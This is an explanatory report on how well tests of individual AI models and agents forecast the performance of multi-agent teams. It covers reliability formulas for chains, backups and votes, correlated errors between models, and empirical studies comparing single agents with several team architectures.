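# Predicting Multi-Agent AI Systems from Tests of Their Components

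## What does it mean for a component test to predict a system?

A multi-agent AI system consists of two or more AI agents that exchange messages or act in a shared environment. Developers build them to divide large jobs, work on several parts at once, and have one agent check another's work. Evaluators, however, usually test AI models one at a time, which leaves the problem of predicting from those results how a team will perform. Psychologists worked on a version of this problem long before language models existed.

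An agent is a language model that has a role, tools and a memory, and acts in repeated steps. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides an agent into three parts: the model, which plans and reasons; the harness, which is the software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to it; and the scaffold, which adds tools, memory and other services. Together, these parts plan, act and observe in a loop. Two agents form a multi-agent system once one can affect the other's actions or the information it has, even if only through a file that both edit.

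In mid-2026 the same authors consulted companies and found that few deliberately connected their agents. The main exception was coding, where an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task and assigns the parts, starts worker agents that run in parallel. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes one such team at the software company Cursor, with hundreds of agents working on a single project.

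A component is any part that evaluators can test on its own, whether a model, an agent, or one stage of a pipeline. The architecture consists of the agents' roles, which agents communicate with each other, and what information each one receives.

A company might use three AI agents to book business trips. The planner turns an employee's request into steps, the executor searches railway and hotel sites and makes the bookings, and the reviewer compares the bookings with the plan, then approves them or sends them back. An employee writes that she has a meeting in Lyon on Tuesday morning and must be home that night. If the planner leaves out the condition about getting home, its plan may call for a hotel and a Wednesday train. The executor books them, and the reviewer approves because the bookings match the plan. The trip is wrong even though the executor and the reviewer both did their jobs.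 The reviewer could have caught the mistake if the system's architecture had also given it the employee's original message, with no change to any of the models.

Real teams are organized this way. In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described a team in which a planner expands a short prompt into a product specification, a generator writes the software, and an evaluator tries out the running program. The engineer told the planner to avoid technical detail, worried that a mistake there would spread into all the later work.

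### Two levels of testing

Component-level evaluation, also called analytic testing, means testing the parts of a system separately and inferring from the results what the whole will do. System-level evaluation means testing the assembled agents, tools and communication channels together. A Microsoft training module gives a hypothetical example of a retailer with 14 specialised agents. On their own tests, the product search agent scores 92%, the order management agent 97% and the returns agent 94%, yet 18% of complex customer interactions go wrong. In one, a customer returns an item and pays for faster shipping on another. Each agent handles its part correctly, but the final reply quotes a refund that ignores the shipping charge.

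If four agents each went wrong 5% of the time, independently, about 19% of requests would contain an error somewhere, so the 18% is less surprising than it looks. A system's result can therefore differ from its component scores without any prediction having failed. The relevant measure is the prediction gap, the difference between the system's observed result and the result someone forecast from the components. Its size depends on how good the forecast was.

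Evaluators have a strong practical reason to want such forecasts. With ten candidate models and three roles, a company could assemble 1,000 different teams, but 30 tests are enough to try every model in every role. Team runs are also expensive, and on one task the Anthropic team cost more than twenty times as much as a single agent. In conventional software testing, engineers similarly test the parts, add integration tests for a limited set of interactions, and infer that the whole will work. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, a mapping of 262 papers, argue that this inference is less reliable for agents, because failures often arise in the interactions between planner, memory, tools and other agents. They still regard component tests as necessary, as does Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), which recommends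 them for finding out where an underperforming system went wrong. But forecasting an unknown fault is harder than locating a known one, and a test that is good for locating faults can be useless for forecasting them.

### What a single-model test leaves out

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) describe an agent system formally as *S* = (*A*, *E*, *C*, Ω), which makes the omissions easy to list. *A* is the set of agents and *E* is the environment they share. *C* is the communication topology, meaning who can send messages to whom. Ω is the orchestration policy, the rules for combining the agents' outputs, overriding an agent, keeping memory between rounds and stopping. When *A* has one member, the system is a single-agent system, and its result on the whole task is the single-agent baseline for judging a team.

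In an independent topology, agents report only to an aggregator. In a centralised one, all messages go through an orchestrator. In a decentralised one, every agent can message every other. A hybrid has an orchestrator and some direct links between agents.

| Element | In the travel team | In a test of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Agents (*A*) | Planner, executor, reviewer | One model, often without its role, tools or memory |
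| Environment (*E*) | Live booking sites, calendars, prices | A fixed set of tasks that the evaluator prepared |
| Topology (*C*) | Planner to executor to reviewer, with a way back to the executor | Absent |
| Orchestration policy (Ω) | The reviewer's approval ends the job | Absent |

A single-model test thus omits the topology and the orchestration policy, replaces the environment, and includes only part of one agent. Evaluators can narrow the last gap by testing the complete agent, but as *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) points out, a score for a complete agent system does not isolate what the language model contributed. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that the score applies to a different agent that runs on the same model.

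Even when an evaluator tests the full agent with all its tools, a solo test omits what the agent would receive from other agents. In the formalism of Kim and colleagues, each agent has a decision function that takes the history so far and returns the next action. After each action, the environment responds, and the action and the resulting observation are added to the agent's history. In a solo test, this history contains the task, the agent's own actions and the environment's replies, while in a team it also contains other agents' plans, claims, mistakes and approvals. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that after several rounds of interaction an agent may behave completely differently from how it behaved at the start.

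An agent's response function gives the probability that it acts in a given way, depending on what other agents have done. A solo test measures that function at a single point, where no other agent has done anything. Emergent behaviour is system behaviour that arises from interaction and does not appear when evaluators test the components alone. It depends on the function's values at the other points, where other agents have acted.

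### Predictive validity

A test of how well job applicants manipulate blocks may forecast something an employer cares about, even though the employer does not care about that skill itself. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives this example and describes the validation procedure: give the test, obtain an independent measure of the outcome of interest for the same subjects, and compute the correlation between the two. The outcome is called the criterion. Predictive validity is how well the test score forecasts a criterion that comes later. If the investigator measures both at about the same time, Cronbach and Meehl call it concurrent validity, though AI researchers sometimes call both kinds of validity "predictive."

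A claim of predictive validity needs a score, a criterion and evidence that links them. For multi-agent systems, the score comes from component tests and the criterion is the behaviour of the deployed system. A high component score alone is not enough to forecast how the system will behave.

Prediction is easy to confuse with reliability and construct validity. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) calls a measurement reliable when its result stays stable across runs and raters. Construct validity means that the test measures the attribute it claims to measure, such as reasoning or honesty. A test can be reliable without predicting anything, and it can predict well even when nobody is sure what it measures, as in the example of the employer with the blocks.

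Current AI benchmarks show both kinds of problem. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found a problem of construct validity: safety benchmarks assigned the same concept often agree only weakly on how the models rank. The same data can also give different answers about what a test measures and what it predicts. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, asked whether four benchmarks of paid professional or agentic work measure anything beyond general ability. A structural analysis found no separate factor for them, but in linear models, three factors predicted scores on those benchmarks better than one general index did.

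A test's validity also depends on what it is used to predict. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tested 23 models on four well-known commonsense benchmarks and eight other tasks that require unstated everyday knowledge. The benchmark scores were consistently useful for predicting results on two of the eight tasks, one about characters' false beliefs and one about physically plausible events, but they predicted sarcasm results poorly. The study also sensibly required the commonsense scores to improve on a forecast from model size and unrelated benchmarks. A component test for teams should meet the same requirement, because we can pick the generally stronger model without it.

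Cronbach and Meehl observed that the criterion is sometimes no more valid than the test, as when researchers check a test of rigidity against a psychiatrist's impressions. Evaluators cannot observe a deployed system before launch, so they compare component scores with the results of a system-level test, which also has errors.

### Four kinds of forecast

"Does the component test predict the system?" can mean at least four things, and each one needs its own check.

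A forecast of the *level* states the system's result as a number, such as "this team will mishandle 10% of trips." Evaluators measure its error in percentage points, usually averaged over several systems. A company that has to budget for refunds needs this kind of forecast.

A ranking is enough for choosing among candidate models. The usual way to measure how well a test predicts that ranking is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the models on the test with the order of the teams built from them. If there are no ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. The value is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Predicting which option is best can be easier than predicting how well it will perform. Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model, partly to measurements of the teams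 themselves, that explained only about 37% of the variance in performance but picked the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations. Rankings can also depend on the role. Lin found GPT-5.2 a better planner than GPT-5.1-Codex, even though OpenAI had trained GPT-5.1-Codex specifically for coding.

A forecast of *direction* concerns the effect of a change to one system, such as whether the failure rate will fall if the company upgrades the executor or adds a second reviewer. The check is sign agreement, the share of changes for which the forecast and the observed result have the same direction. Direction can be hard to forecast because the effect of adding a component can depend on the other components, as the Anthropic engineer found. With Claude Opus 4.5, the evaluator agent caught meaningful faults across the whole build. After the move to Opus 4.6, it became unnecessary overhead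 on tasks that the generator now handled well alone.

Safety cases often rest on a *bound*, a claim that the team will never exceed a stated failure rate or make a certain kind of payment. Evaluators check a bound by counting exceedances, the cases in which the outcome was worse than the bound allowed. Average error is unsuitable because a forecast can be close on average and still miss the one disaster. Bounds on the team's members imply a bound for the team only if the property composes, meaning that the system has it whenever every component has it.

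Bounds on rare failures are hard to check. Even if 300 independent runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying a failure rate from simulation by a safety factor, with a larger factor when evaluators are less confident that the simulation resembles the deployment. Choosing the size of the factor still requires judgement.

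An invented example shows how much these forecasts can differ. The travel company tests models A, B and C alone, then builds three teams, each with one model in all three roles. It makes the simplest forecast, that each team will fail as often as its model does alone.

| Model | Solo failure rate | Team failure rate | Error | Team failure rate, one number altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 17% | 12 points | **35%** |
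| B | 10% | 24% | 14 points | 24% |
| C | 15% | 31% | 16 points | 31% |

The forecast predicts the level of failure poorly. Every team fails at least twice as often as forecast, and the average error is 14 points. But it ranks the teams perfectly (ρ = 1), so a company that picked model A would have picked the best team. It also gets the directions right, since every switch to a model with a better solo score lowers the team's failure rate. If the company had promised that no team would fail on more than 25% of trips, team C would have exceeded that limit.

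Evaluators can also correct the error in level. Adding 14 points to each solo rate gives forecasts of 19%, 24% and 29%, none more than 2 points off. They would have to confirm that the correction works on teams whose results weren't used to calculate it. Gevers and Daelemans took a similar precaution by predicting each family of models only from the other families.

If team A's failure rate were 35% instead of 17%, the solo scores would no longer predict how the teams rank. This could happen if model A, when it reviews, overlooks the same mistakes that it makes when it plans. Such correlated errors, the tendency of agents to fail on the same cases, would not show in A's solo score. Team A would go from best to worst, ρ would drop from 1 to −0.5, and only one of the three possible switches between models, from C to B, would still have the effect that the solo scores implied. The 14-point correction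 would leave team A's forecast 16 points too low, and adding the same constant to all three scores could not make them rank the teams correctly.

The original perfect ranking was weak evidence in any case. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so a test with no predictive value would rank them correctly by chance one time in six.

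## When can a system's result be calculated from its parts?

The travel company forecast that each team would fail as often as its model did alone, without considering how the agents' work fits together. A team should fail more often than any of its members if every agent has to do its part correctly, and less often if one success is enough. For a few simple arrangements, evaluators can calculate the team's success rate from the agents' scores, but the calculation relies on assumptions that AI agents often violate.

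### Chains, backups and votes

Suppose that booking a trip takes five steps, that the agents get each step right 95% of the time, and that any mistake spoils the trip because no later step repairs it. If the steps fail independently, meaning that a mistake at one step does not change the chance of a mistake at another, the success rates multiply, and the trip goes right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). Engineers call this arrangement a series system. Its general formula is *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ, where each *p* is the success rate of one step.

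Evaluators can put bounds on the system's success rate even if they don't know whether the steps fail independently. The rate is highest, at 95%, when all five steps fail on the same trips, and lowest, at 75%, when every failure falls on a different trip. A company that has to promise a maximum failure rate can therefore promise 25%, provided that each step achieves its 95% inside the system.

In a backup arrangement, *N* agents attempt the same job and one success is enough. If each agent succeeds independently with probability *p*, the team's success rate is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, because the team fails only if every agent fails. With three agents at 80%, the rate is 99.2%. The formula holds only if the team can recognise a successful attempt, as it can when success means that a program passes all its tests. Otherwise the team may deliver a wrong answer even though one agent found the right one.

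Teams without such a check often take a vote. With three independent agents at 80%, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is right 89.6% of the time. For any odd *N*, the formula adds up the probabilities of every outcome in which more than half of the agents are right:

P(majority right) = Σ C(*N*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, for all *k* > *N*/2,

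where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* agents out of *N*. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, states that the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows, if the voters are independent and each is right more than half the time. With worse voters, the effect reverses. Three agents that are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35% of the time.

When agents fail on the same jobs, a chain succeeds more often, because several mistakes spoil one trip instead of several. But a backup, and usually a vote, succeeds less often, because the agents that should make up for a failure fail too. If three agents each succeed 80% of the time and fail on exactly the same jobs, the backup and the vote also succeed only 80% of the time.

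In 1972, the psychologist Ivan Steiner classified group tasks by how a group combines its members' contributions. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) applied this classification to teams of language models in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*. Three of Steiner's types correspond to simple formulas.

| Steiner's type | How the group gets its result | Forecast for independent members | Example |
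|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive | Every member must succeed | *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ | Planning, booking and confirming a trip |
| Disjunctive | One correct answer is enough, if the group selects it | 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ with a perfect check, or the majority formula with a vote | Several agents answer the same visa question |
| Compensatory | The group averages its members' estimates | Squared error of *b*² + σ²/*N* | Several agents estimate next year's travel budget |

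In the compensatory formula, *b* is the members' bias, the amount by which they are wrong on average, and σ² is the variance of their estimates. Averaging more estimates reduces the variance but not the bias. If every agent leaves out the summer rise in hotel prices, averaging a hundred budget estimates will not correct the underestimate.

Steiner also described additive tasks, in which the group adds up its members' outputs, and discretionary tasks, in which the group decides how to combine them. If an orchestrator chooses case by case whether to vote, average or delegate, the task is discretionary, and evaluators have no fixed rule for calculating the system's result. As Fortuna and Bertalanič point out, the types describe how a system combines answers rather than a property of a benchmark, so evaluators have to look at the architecture before they choose a formula.

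### Effective team size

Let ρ now stand for the correlation between two agents' errors (in the previous section it was a rank correlation). If each agent's error has variance σ² and every pair of agents has the same correlation, the variance of the average of *N* errors is

σ² × (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) / *N*.

With independent agents, ρ is zero and the variance is σ²/*N*. We can therefore ask how many independent agents would give the same variance as the correlated team. The answer is the effective team size:

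*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

The formula comes from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish used it in 1965 for samples of people who resemble their neighbours. With 30 agents and ρ = 0.6, it gives an effective size of 30/18.4, or about 1.6. Adding more agents barely helps, because the effective size cannot exceed 1/ρ, which here is about 1.7. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a similar limit for ensembles of language models. When every pair of models has the same correlation, adding models does not necessarily drive the error rate to zero. The effective size describes the variance of an average, so evaluators can't get a team's accuracy by putting 1.6 into the voting formula.

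Thirty runs of one model might seem independent, since no run affects another. For any single question, they are. But questions differ in difficulty, and all 30 runs face the same question with the same model. If *p*ₖ is the model's chance of answering question *k* correctly and *p̄* is its average over all questions, then the correlation between two runs' successes is

ρ = Var(*p*ₖ) / (*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)).

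It is zero if every question is equally hard for the model, and one if the model always gets some questions right and always gets the others wrong.

In an invented example, a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions about visas. It always gets 75 right, but it has only a 20% chance of getting each of the other 25 right, perhaps because a rule changed after its training. Its average accuracy is 80%, and ρ is 0.75. A majority of three runs is right only 10.4% of the time on the hard questions, so the vote gets 77.6% of all questions right. This is worse than asking once, and well below the 89.6% that the simple formula gave for three agents at 80%. With a very large team, accuracy falls to 75%, because the majority is almost certain to be wrong on every hard question.

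The same thing happens when there are more than two possible answers. As the number of runs grows, each answer's share of the vote approaches the probability that the model gives that answer, so the model's most common answer wins. Voting therefore removes occasional mistakes on questions the model usually gets right, along with occasional correct answers on questions where it usually gives a particular wrong one. The accuracy of a large team approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. A correct answer can win without a majority, for example when the model gives it 40% of the time and its mistakes are all different.

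### A successful forecast

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this account in September 2026 on 13 open-weight models with 3 to 20 billion parameters. They formed teams of up to 30 agents, with every agent in a team running the same model, and tested them on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. In the first round, each agent answered alone, and the team's answer was the most common one.

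To forecast the vote of a team of *N* agents, the researchers recorded how often each model gave each answer to each question, using up to 90 answers from its 30-agent teams. They then drew *N* answers at random from this record and counted the vote, repeating this 200 times per question. Across 650 combinations of model, benchmark and team size, the forecast accuracy differed from the observed accuracy by an average of 0.48 percentage points. Nine tenths of these combinations involved teams of sizes other than 30, which had answered in separate runs. The largest errors came from a competition mathematics benchmark, where the evaluation software treated equivalent answers as the same even if they were written differently, and the forecast did not.

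Forecasts based only on average scores would have been badly wrong. On a set of grade-school math problems, a single agent was right 34.3% of the time on average. For 30 independent agents with that score, the backup formula gives a nearly 100% chance that at least one is right, but the observed figure was 54.4%. With voting, the 30-agent teams scored 34.3%, the same as the single-agent average. On all five benchmarks, going from two agents to 30 raised voting accuracy by at most 1.3 points.

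The successful forecast used the same models and a rule almost as simple. It worked because the researchers had a record of the answers to each question, which contained the correlation that the average score omits. The agents also had identical instructions and never saw one another's answers, and the researchers could simulate the fixed voting rule. The forecast was for new runs on the same questions. A company that tests its agents on last year's travel requests has a harder task, because next year's requests may include a larger share of difficult ones.

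Estimation problems gave a similar result. Ten of the models answered 529 problems that call for a rough calculation, such as how far all the people in Australia would reach if they joined hands in a line. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured errors in orders of magnitude and averaged the estimates on that scale. Each model's bias on individual problems made up about 87% of its squared error, so even an infinitely large team could remove only about 13%. The compensatory formula, with a separate bias for each problem, predicted the teams' squared error to within 0.6% on average. About a quarter of the problems had implausible reference answers, but without those problems, bias still made up 82% of the error.

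Some of these numbers depend on the set-up. The instructions told the models to state an answer before explaining it, which lowers accuracy. Two models reasoned first anyway and gained 7.2 and 2.8 points from voting, while the others gained at most one point. The resampling method predicted both results well. Making answers more random did not have the same effect as reasoning first. At a higher sampling temperature, one model more often had at least one correct answer among its 30, but the added answers were mostly wrong, and the vote hardly changed.

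### What changes when agents see one another's answers

In two further rounds, each agent saw its own previous answer and those of its teammates and could revise. On the grade-school problems, five-agent teams' accuracy rose from 34.1% to 61.9%. A forecast from the agents' independent answers would have been about 28 points too low, although the same method had been nearly perfect a round earlier. Independent answers don't measure how an agent responds to earlier answers, which determines how it revises.

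The improvement was nearly the same with one teammate (26.5 points) as with 29 (26.6 points). Much of it probably came from a second chance to think, since the agents had first answered without reasoning. An earlier study by the same two researchers, *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), supports this explanation. It compared real debate with two controls. In one, an agent saw only its own earlier answer, and in the other it saw answers to unrelated questions. Reconsidering alone raised accuracy by up to 18 points, and the result with real teammates differed from that by no more than 3 points.

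Bertalanič and Fortuna found that seeing teammates' answers did make the agents more alike. On a set of difficult arithmetic problems, debate raised agreement between agents from 0.51 to 0.78, where 1 means that they all give the same answer. Greater agreement doesn't always make the answers more accurate. In the Australia problem, the correct distance was about 46,000 kilometres. Four of five agents answered between 2,500 and 4,000 kilometres, and the fifth answered 25,000. After seeing the others' answers, the fifth agent divided its own by ten to match the majority, even though it had been told that consensus was not the goal.

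Once agents interact, then, evaluators can no longer measure ρ by running them separately. Bertalanič and Fortuna could still forecast how much variety in answers larger teams would keep. They fitted a curve to teams of two, three and five agents and extended it to teams of up to 30, with an average error of at most 12%. But their method requires testing small teams of agents that already interact. The next section covers how well such teams perform.

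### Different developers, same mistakes

A company could try to get independent agents by using models from different developers. Software engineers had the same idea long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the versions vote on every output. If the versions fail independently, a majority is very unlikely to fail together.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers ran every version on a million random test cases. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two versions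 failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates.

Programmers at the two universities made some of the same mistakes. More than one, for example, forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to the same errors. Variation in difficulty produces a correlation between runs of one model in the same way. Knight and Leveson found that a calculation that assumes independence can greatly overestimate reliability, but they did not conclude that voting is useless.

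Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI programmers. They asked five coding agents, running 23 models, to write the missile program in three programming languages, and 48 versions passed the entry test. At least two versions failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if versions failed independently. Many versions made the same geometric error, using a circle through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Groups of versions that failed on identical inputs included versions written by different developers' models and in different languages.

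Majority voting still reduced failures by about two thirds, from 387 for the average version to 131 for the average group of three. But if versions had failed independently at the rates Ron and colleagues measured, the average group would have failed about 0.3 times. The simple formula would have correctly predicted that voting helps, but underestimated the number of failures by a factor of several hundred.

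*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measures the shortfall on a wider range of programming problems. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. A vote among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement possible if the programs failed independently, but only 24% when the same model had written all five. Mixing models therefore recovers part of the missing improvement, while changing the prompt made almost no difference.

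Models also share mistakes when they answer questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard with four-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. If that pattern continues, agents built on better models will be more accurate individually, but their errors will be less independent.

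Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, compared a panel's accuracy with the forecast for independent voters. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the effective panel size was 2.2. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote. The panel reached 72.0%, almost the same as its best member. Kohli found that the difficulty of questions on which human annotators disagreed accounted for only 7% of this gap. Similarly, *Hidden Clones* (2026) found that 17 image question-answering models from eight families were equivalent to between 2.5 and 3.6 independent voters.

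When models' errors are correlated, evaluators can't calculate the accuracy of a vote from average scores alone. They can still calculate it by counting the votes on each question, if they have recorded every model's answers to the same questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports such a count for 15 models. The vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Evaluators could not have predicted from the individual scores alone that the vote would do worse than the best model.

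Records of shared errors can also help in choosing models for questions they have not seen. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) describes a method for choosing three models from a pool of 11, based on their accuracy and on how much their errors and answer preferences overlapped on development questions. On separate test questions, the chosen teams averaged 75.5%, compared with 74.7% for teams chosen by accuracy alone. The gain is small, but the only extra requirement is to keep each model's answers instead of just its total score.

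Mixing models is more useful for estimates. Fortuna and Bertalanič averaged the answers of five models from different developers and got an error 26% smaller than the average model's. The models' biases were similar but not identical, so they partly cancelled out.

### Replacing one module

Many systems consist of different modules in sequence, such as the planner and executor in the travel team. A company that wants to upgrade one module needs to know whether this will improve the whole system. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that a system often performs better when any one of its modules does, as long as the others stay fixed. The company can therefore predict that a better module will probably improve the system, but it can't calculate how well the system will perform.

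The LLMSelector method goes through a system's modules one at a time. Another language model judges how well each candidate model performs in the module's role, and LLMSelector assigns the best one. On six tasks, with models from the GPT-4o generation, the resulting systems scored 5 to 70 points higher than the best system that used a single model throughout.

The largest gain came from a two-module system. The first module had to find the right entry in a table of 200 small arithmetic problems, and the second had to solve it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the entry but got the arithmetic wrong, so using it for both modules scored 0%. Gemini 1.5 Pro made no arithmetic mistakes but often picked the wrong entry, and using it for both scored 30%. With Claude as the first module and Gemini as the second, the system scored 100%, as the series formula predicts.

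Testing only complete systems, one replacement at a time, could have missed this solution. When GPT-4o mini did both jobs, replacing it in either module alone brought no improvement, because the other module still caused errors. The judge of individual modules identified Claude as better at finding entries, which led LLMSelector to the right pair after trying 10 of the 25 possible combinations.

Chen and colleagues prove that their method finds the best combination of models if two conditions hold. First, a model that is better than another in one role must stay at least as good whichever models fill the other roles. Second, putting a better model in one role must never worsen performance in another. They acknowledge that these conditions don't always hold in practice.

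A new upstream module can violate the second condition by changing the inputs that the next module receives. Suppose that the travel company's old planner writes a correct plan 90% of the time, always as a numbered list. The executor books correctly from 98% of correct lists, so 88% of trips go right. A new planner is correct 96% of the time but writes half of its plans as ordinary paragraphs, and the executor books correctly from only 70% of correct plans in that form. Multiplying the new planner's score by the executor's old one gives a forecast that 94% of trips will go right. But the executor, though unchanged, now succeeds on only 84% of correct plans, so 81% of trips go right, fewer than with the old planner.

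The executor's 98% was an average over a particular mix of inputs. Written out in full, the probability of a successful trip is

P(success) = Σ P(*x*) × P(success | *x*),

where *x* runs over the kinds of plan that the planner can produce. A new planner changes P(*x*) and leaves the executor's ability on any given kind of plan as it was. Evaluators can repair the forecast by testing the executor on a sample of the new planner's plans, which would give 84% and the correct product. A formal contract that fixes what form a plan must take would also prevent this particular shift.

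### Conditions for a reliable calculation

Evaluators can calculate a system's result from its parts under these conditions:

- **Known rule:** The architecture fixes how the system combines its parts' outputs, and the formula includes every check, retry and correction.
- **Same components:** The tested agents have the models, instructions, tools and settings that they will have in the system.
- **Same inputs:** Each part's test cases resemble what it will receive in use, in kind and in difficulty. For a downstream module, they come from the upstream module that the system will actually contain.
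- **No unmodelled influence:** Agents that vote or serve as backups don't see one another's work before they answer. In a chain, information passes only along the links that the calculation covers.
- **Known dependence:** Evaluators have recorded results case by case and can count shared failures, or they have evidence that failures are independent. For a chain, they can do without both if a lower limit on its success rate is enough.
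- **Reliable selection:** If the forecast counts one success as enough, the system has a dependable way to recognise it.

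## Do strong individual models make strong teams?

When agents answer separately and then vote, evaluators can forecast the team's accuracy from a record of its members' answers, as Fortuna and Bertalanič did. Most teams also divide the work or discuss it, and there is no general formula for how this affects the result. Researchers therefore test the same models alone and in teams, and check how well the solo scores predict the team scores.

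### One agent against four kinds of team

The largest of these comparisons is a scaling study that Kim and colleagues published in December 2025 and later extended. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, both as single agents and in four team architectures (independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid). Anthropic withdrew one of the models before the last two benchmarks, which left 260 configurations, each a combination of model, architecture and benchmark. The researchers gave every configuration the same tools and task instructions, and matched the total number of steps available to teams and single agents.

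On average, the teams scored 0.3% below the single agents, but the results varied greatly between benchmarks. Changes in this table are relative to the single-agent score, so +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
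| Office work (Workbench) | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

Kim and colleagues explain the two extremes by how easily the work divides. In financial analysis, one agent can study news and regulation while a second reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and the orchestrator combines their findings. A single agent has to do these tasks in sequence and tends to make little progress on any of them. In Minecraft, a single agent makes a stone wall in three steps: it looks up the recipe, places the stone and crafts the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe and another check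 the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the agents used up steps exchanging messages.

Single agents did almost equally well at financial analysis and command-line work. Using a centralised team raised performance by 81% on financial analysis but lowered it by 19% on command-line work. An evaluator would have had no reason to expect this difference from the solo scores alone.

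Computing effort was only loosely matched. As Yang and Shi (2026) point out in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, the centralised teams averaged 27.7 turns and the single agents 7.2, and Kim and colleagues describe no token limit on individual runs. Some of the teams' gains may therefore come from extra work. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports a stricter comparison on simulated household tasks, with equal numbers of model calls. The team scored 1.5 percentage points higher than the single agent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

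### Predicting scores and predicting choices

Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation that predicts a configuration's success rate. Its predictors include the model's score on a general intelligence index, the number of agents, the number of tools and a single agent's baseline performance. Other predictors measure coordination, including how many extra turns a team takes, how many messages its agents send and how similar their outputs are. The equation also contains nine interactions, which are products of two predictors. With these, it can represent effects such as extra agents helping less when a single agent already does well.

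To test the equation, the researchers repeatedly fitted it to four fifths of the configurations and used it to predict the success rates of the rest. The cross-validated R² was 0.373, so the squared error was about 37% smaller than if they had always guessed the average success rate. A simpler version with only the intelligence index, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360. Adding the coordination measurements and the single-agent baseline gave 0.358, and adding the interactions brought it to 0.373. These differences are much smaller than the variation between test rounds, which had a standard deviation of 0.17. Measuring how the teams coordinated therefore did almost nothing to improve on predictions a developer could make before building a team.

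Kim and colleagues improved the prediction more by replacing the intelligence index with each model's average solo score on the six benchmarks, which raised R² to 0.413. The two measures had a correlation of only 0.45, so a model's results on exam-style questions are a poor substitute for testing it as an agent. The improvement is partly circular, though, because the solo runs make up a fifth of the 260 configurations being predicted.

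The accuracy of the forecasts also depended on which tasks the study included. An earlier version, which Kim and colleagues summarised in January 2026, covered 180 configurations on four benchmarks and had an R² of 0.513. The R² fell to 0.373 when they added software repair and command-line work. They acknowledge that absolute success rates are hard to predict on a benchmark they did not use to fit the equation.

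Yet the same equation correctly predicted the best of the five architectures for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 54% for forecasts from model capability alone and the 20% expected from random choice. As with the travel company's three teams, forecasts can be far off and still identify the best option if the errors are about equal for every option.

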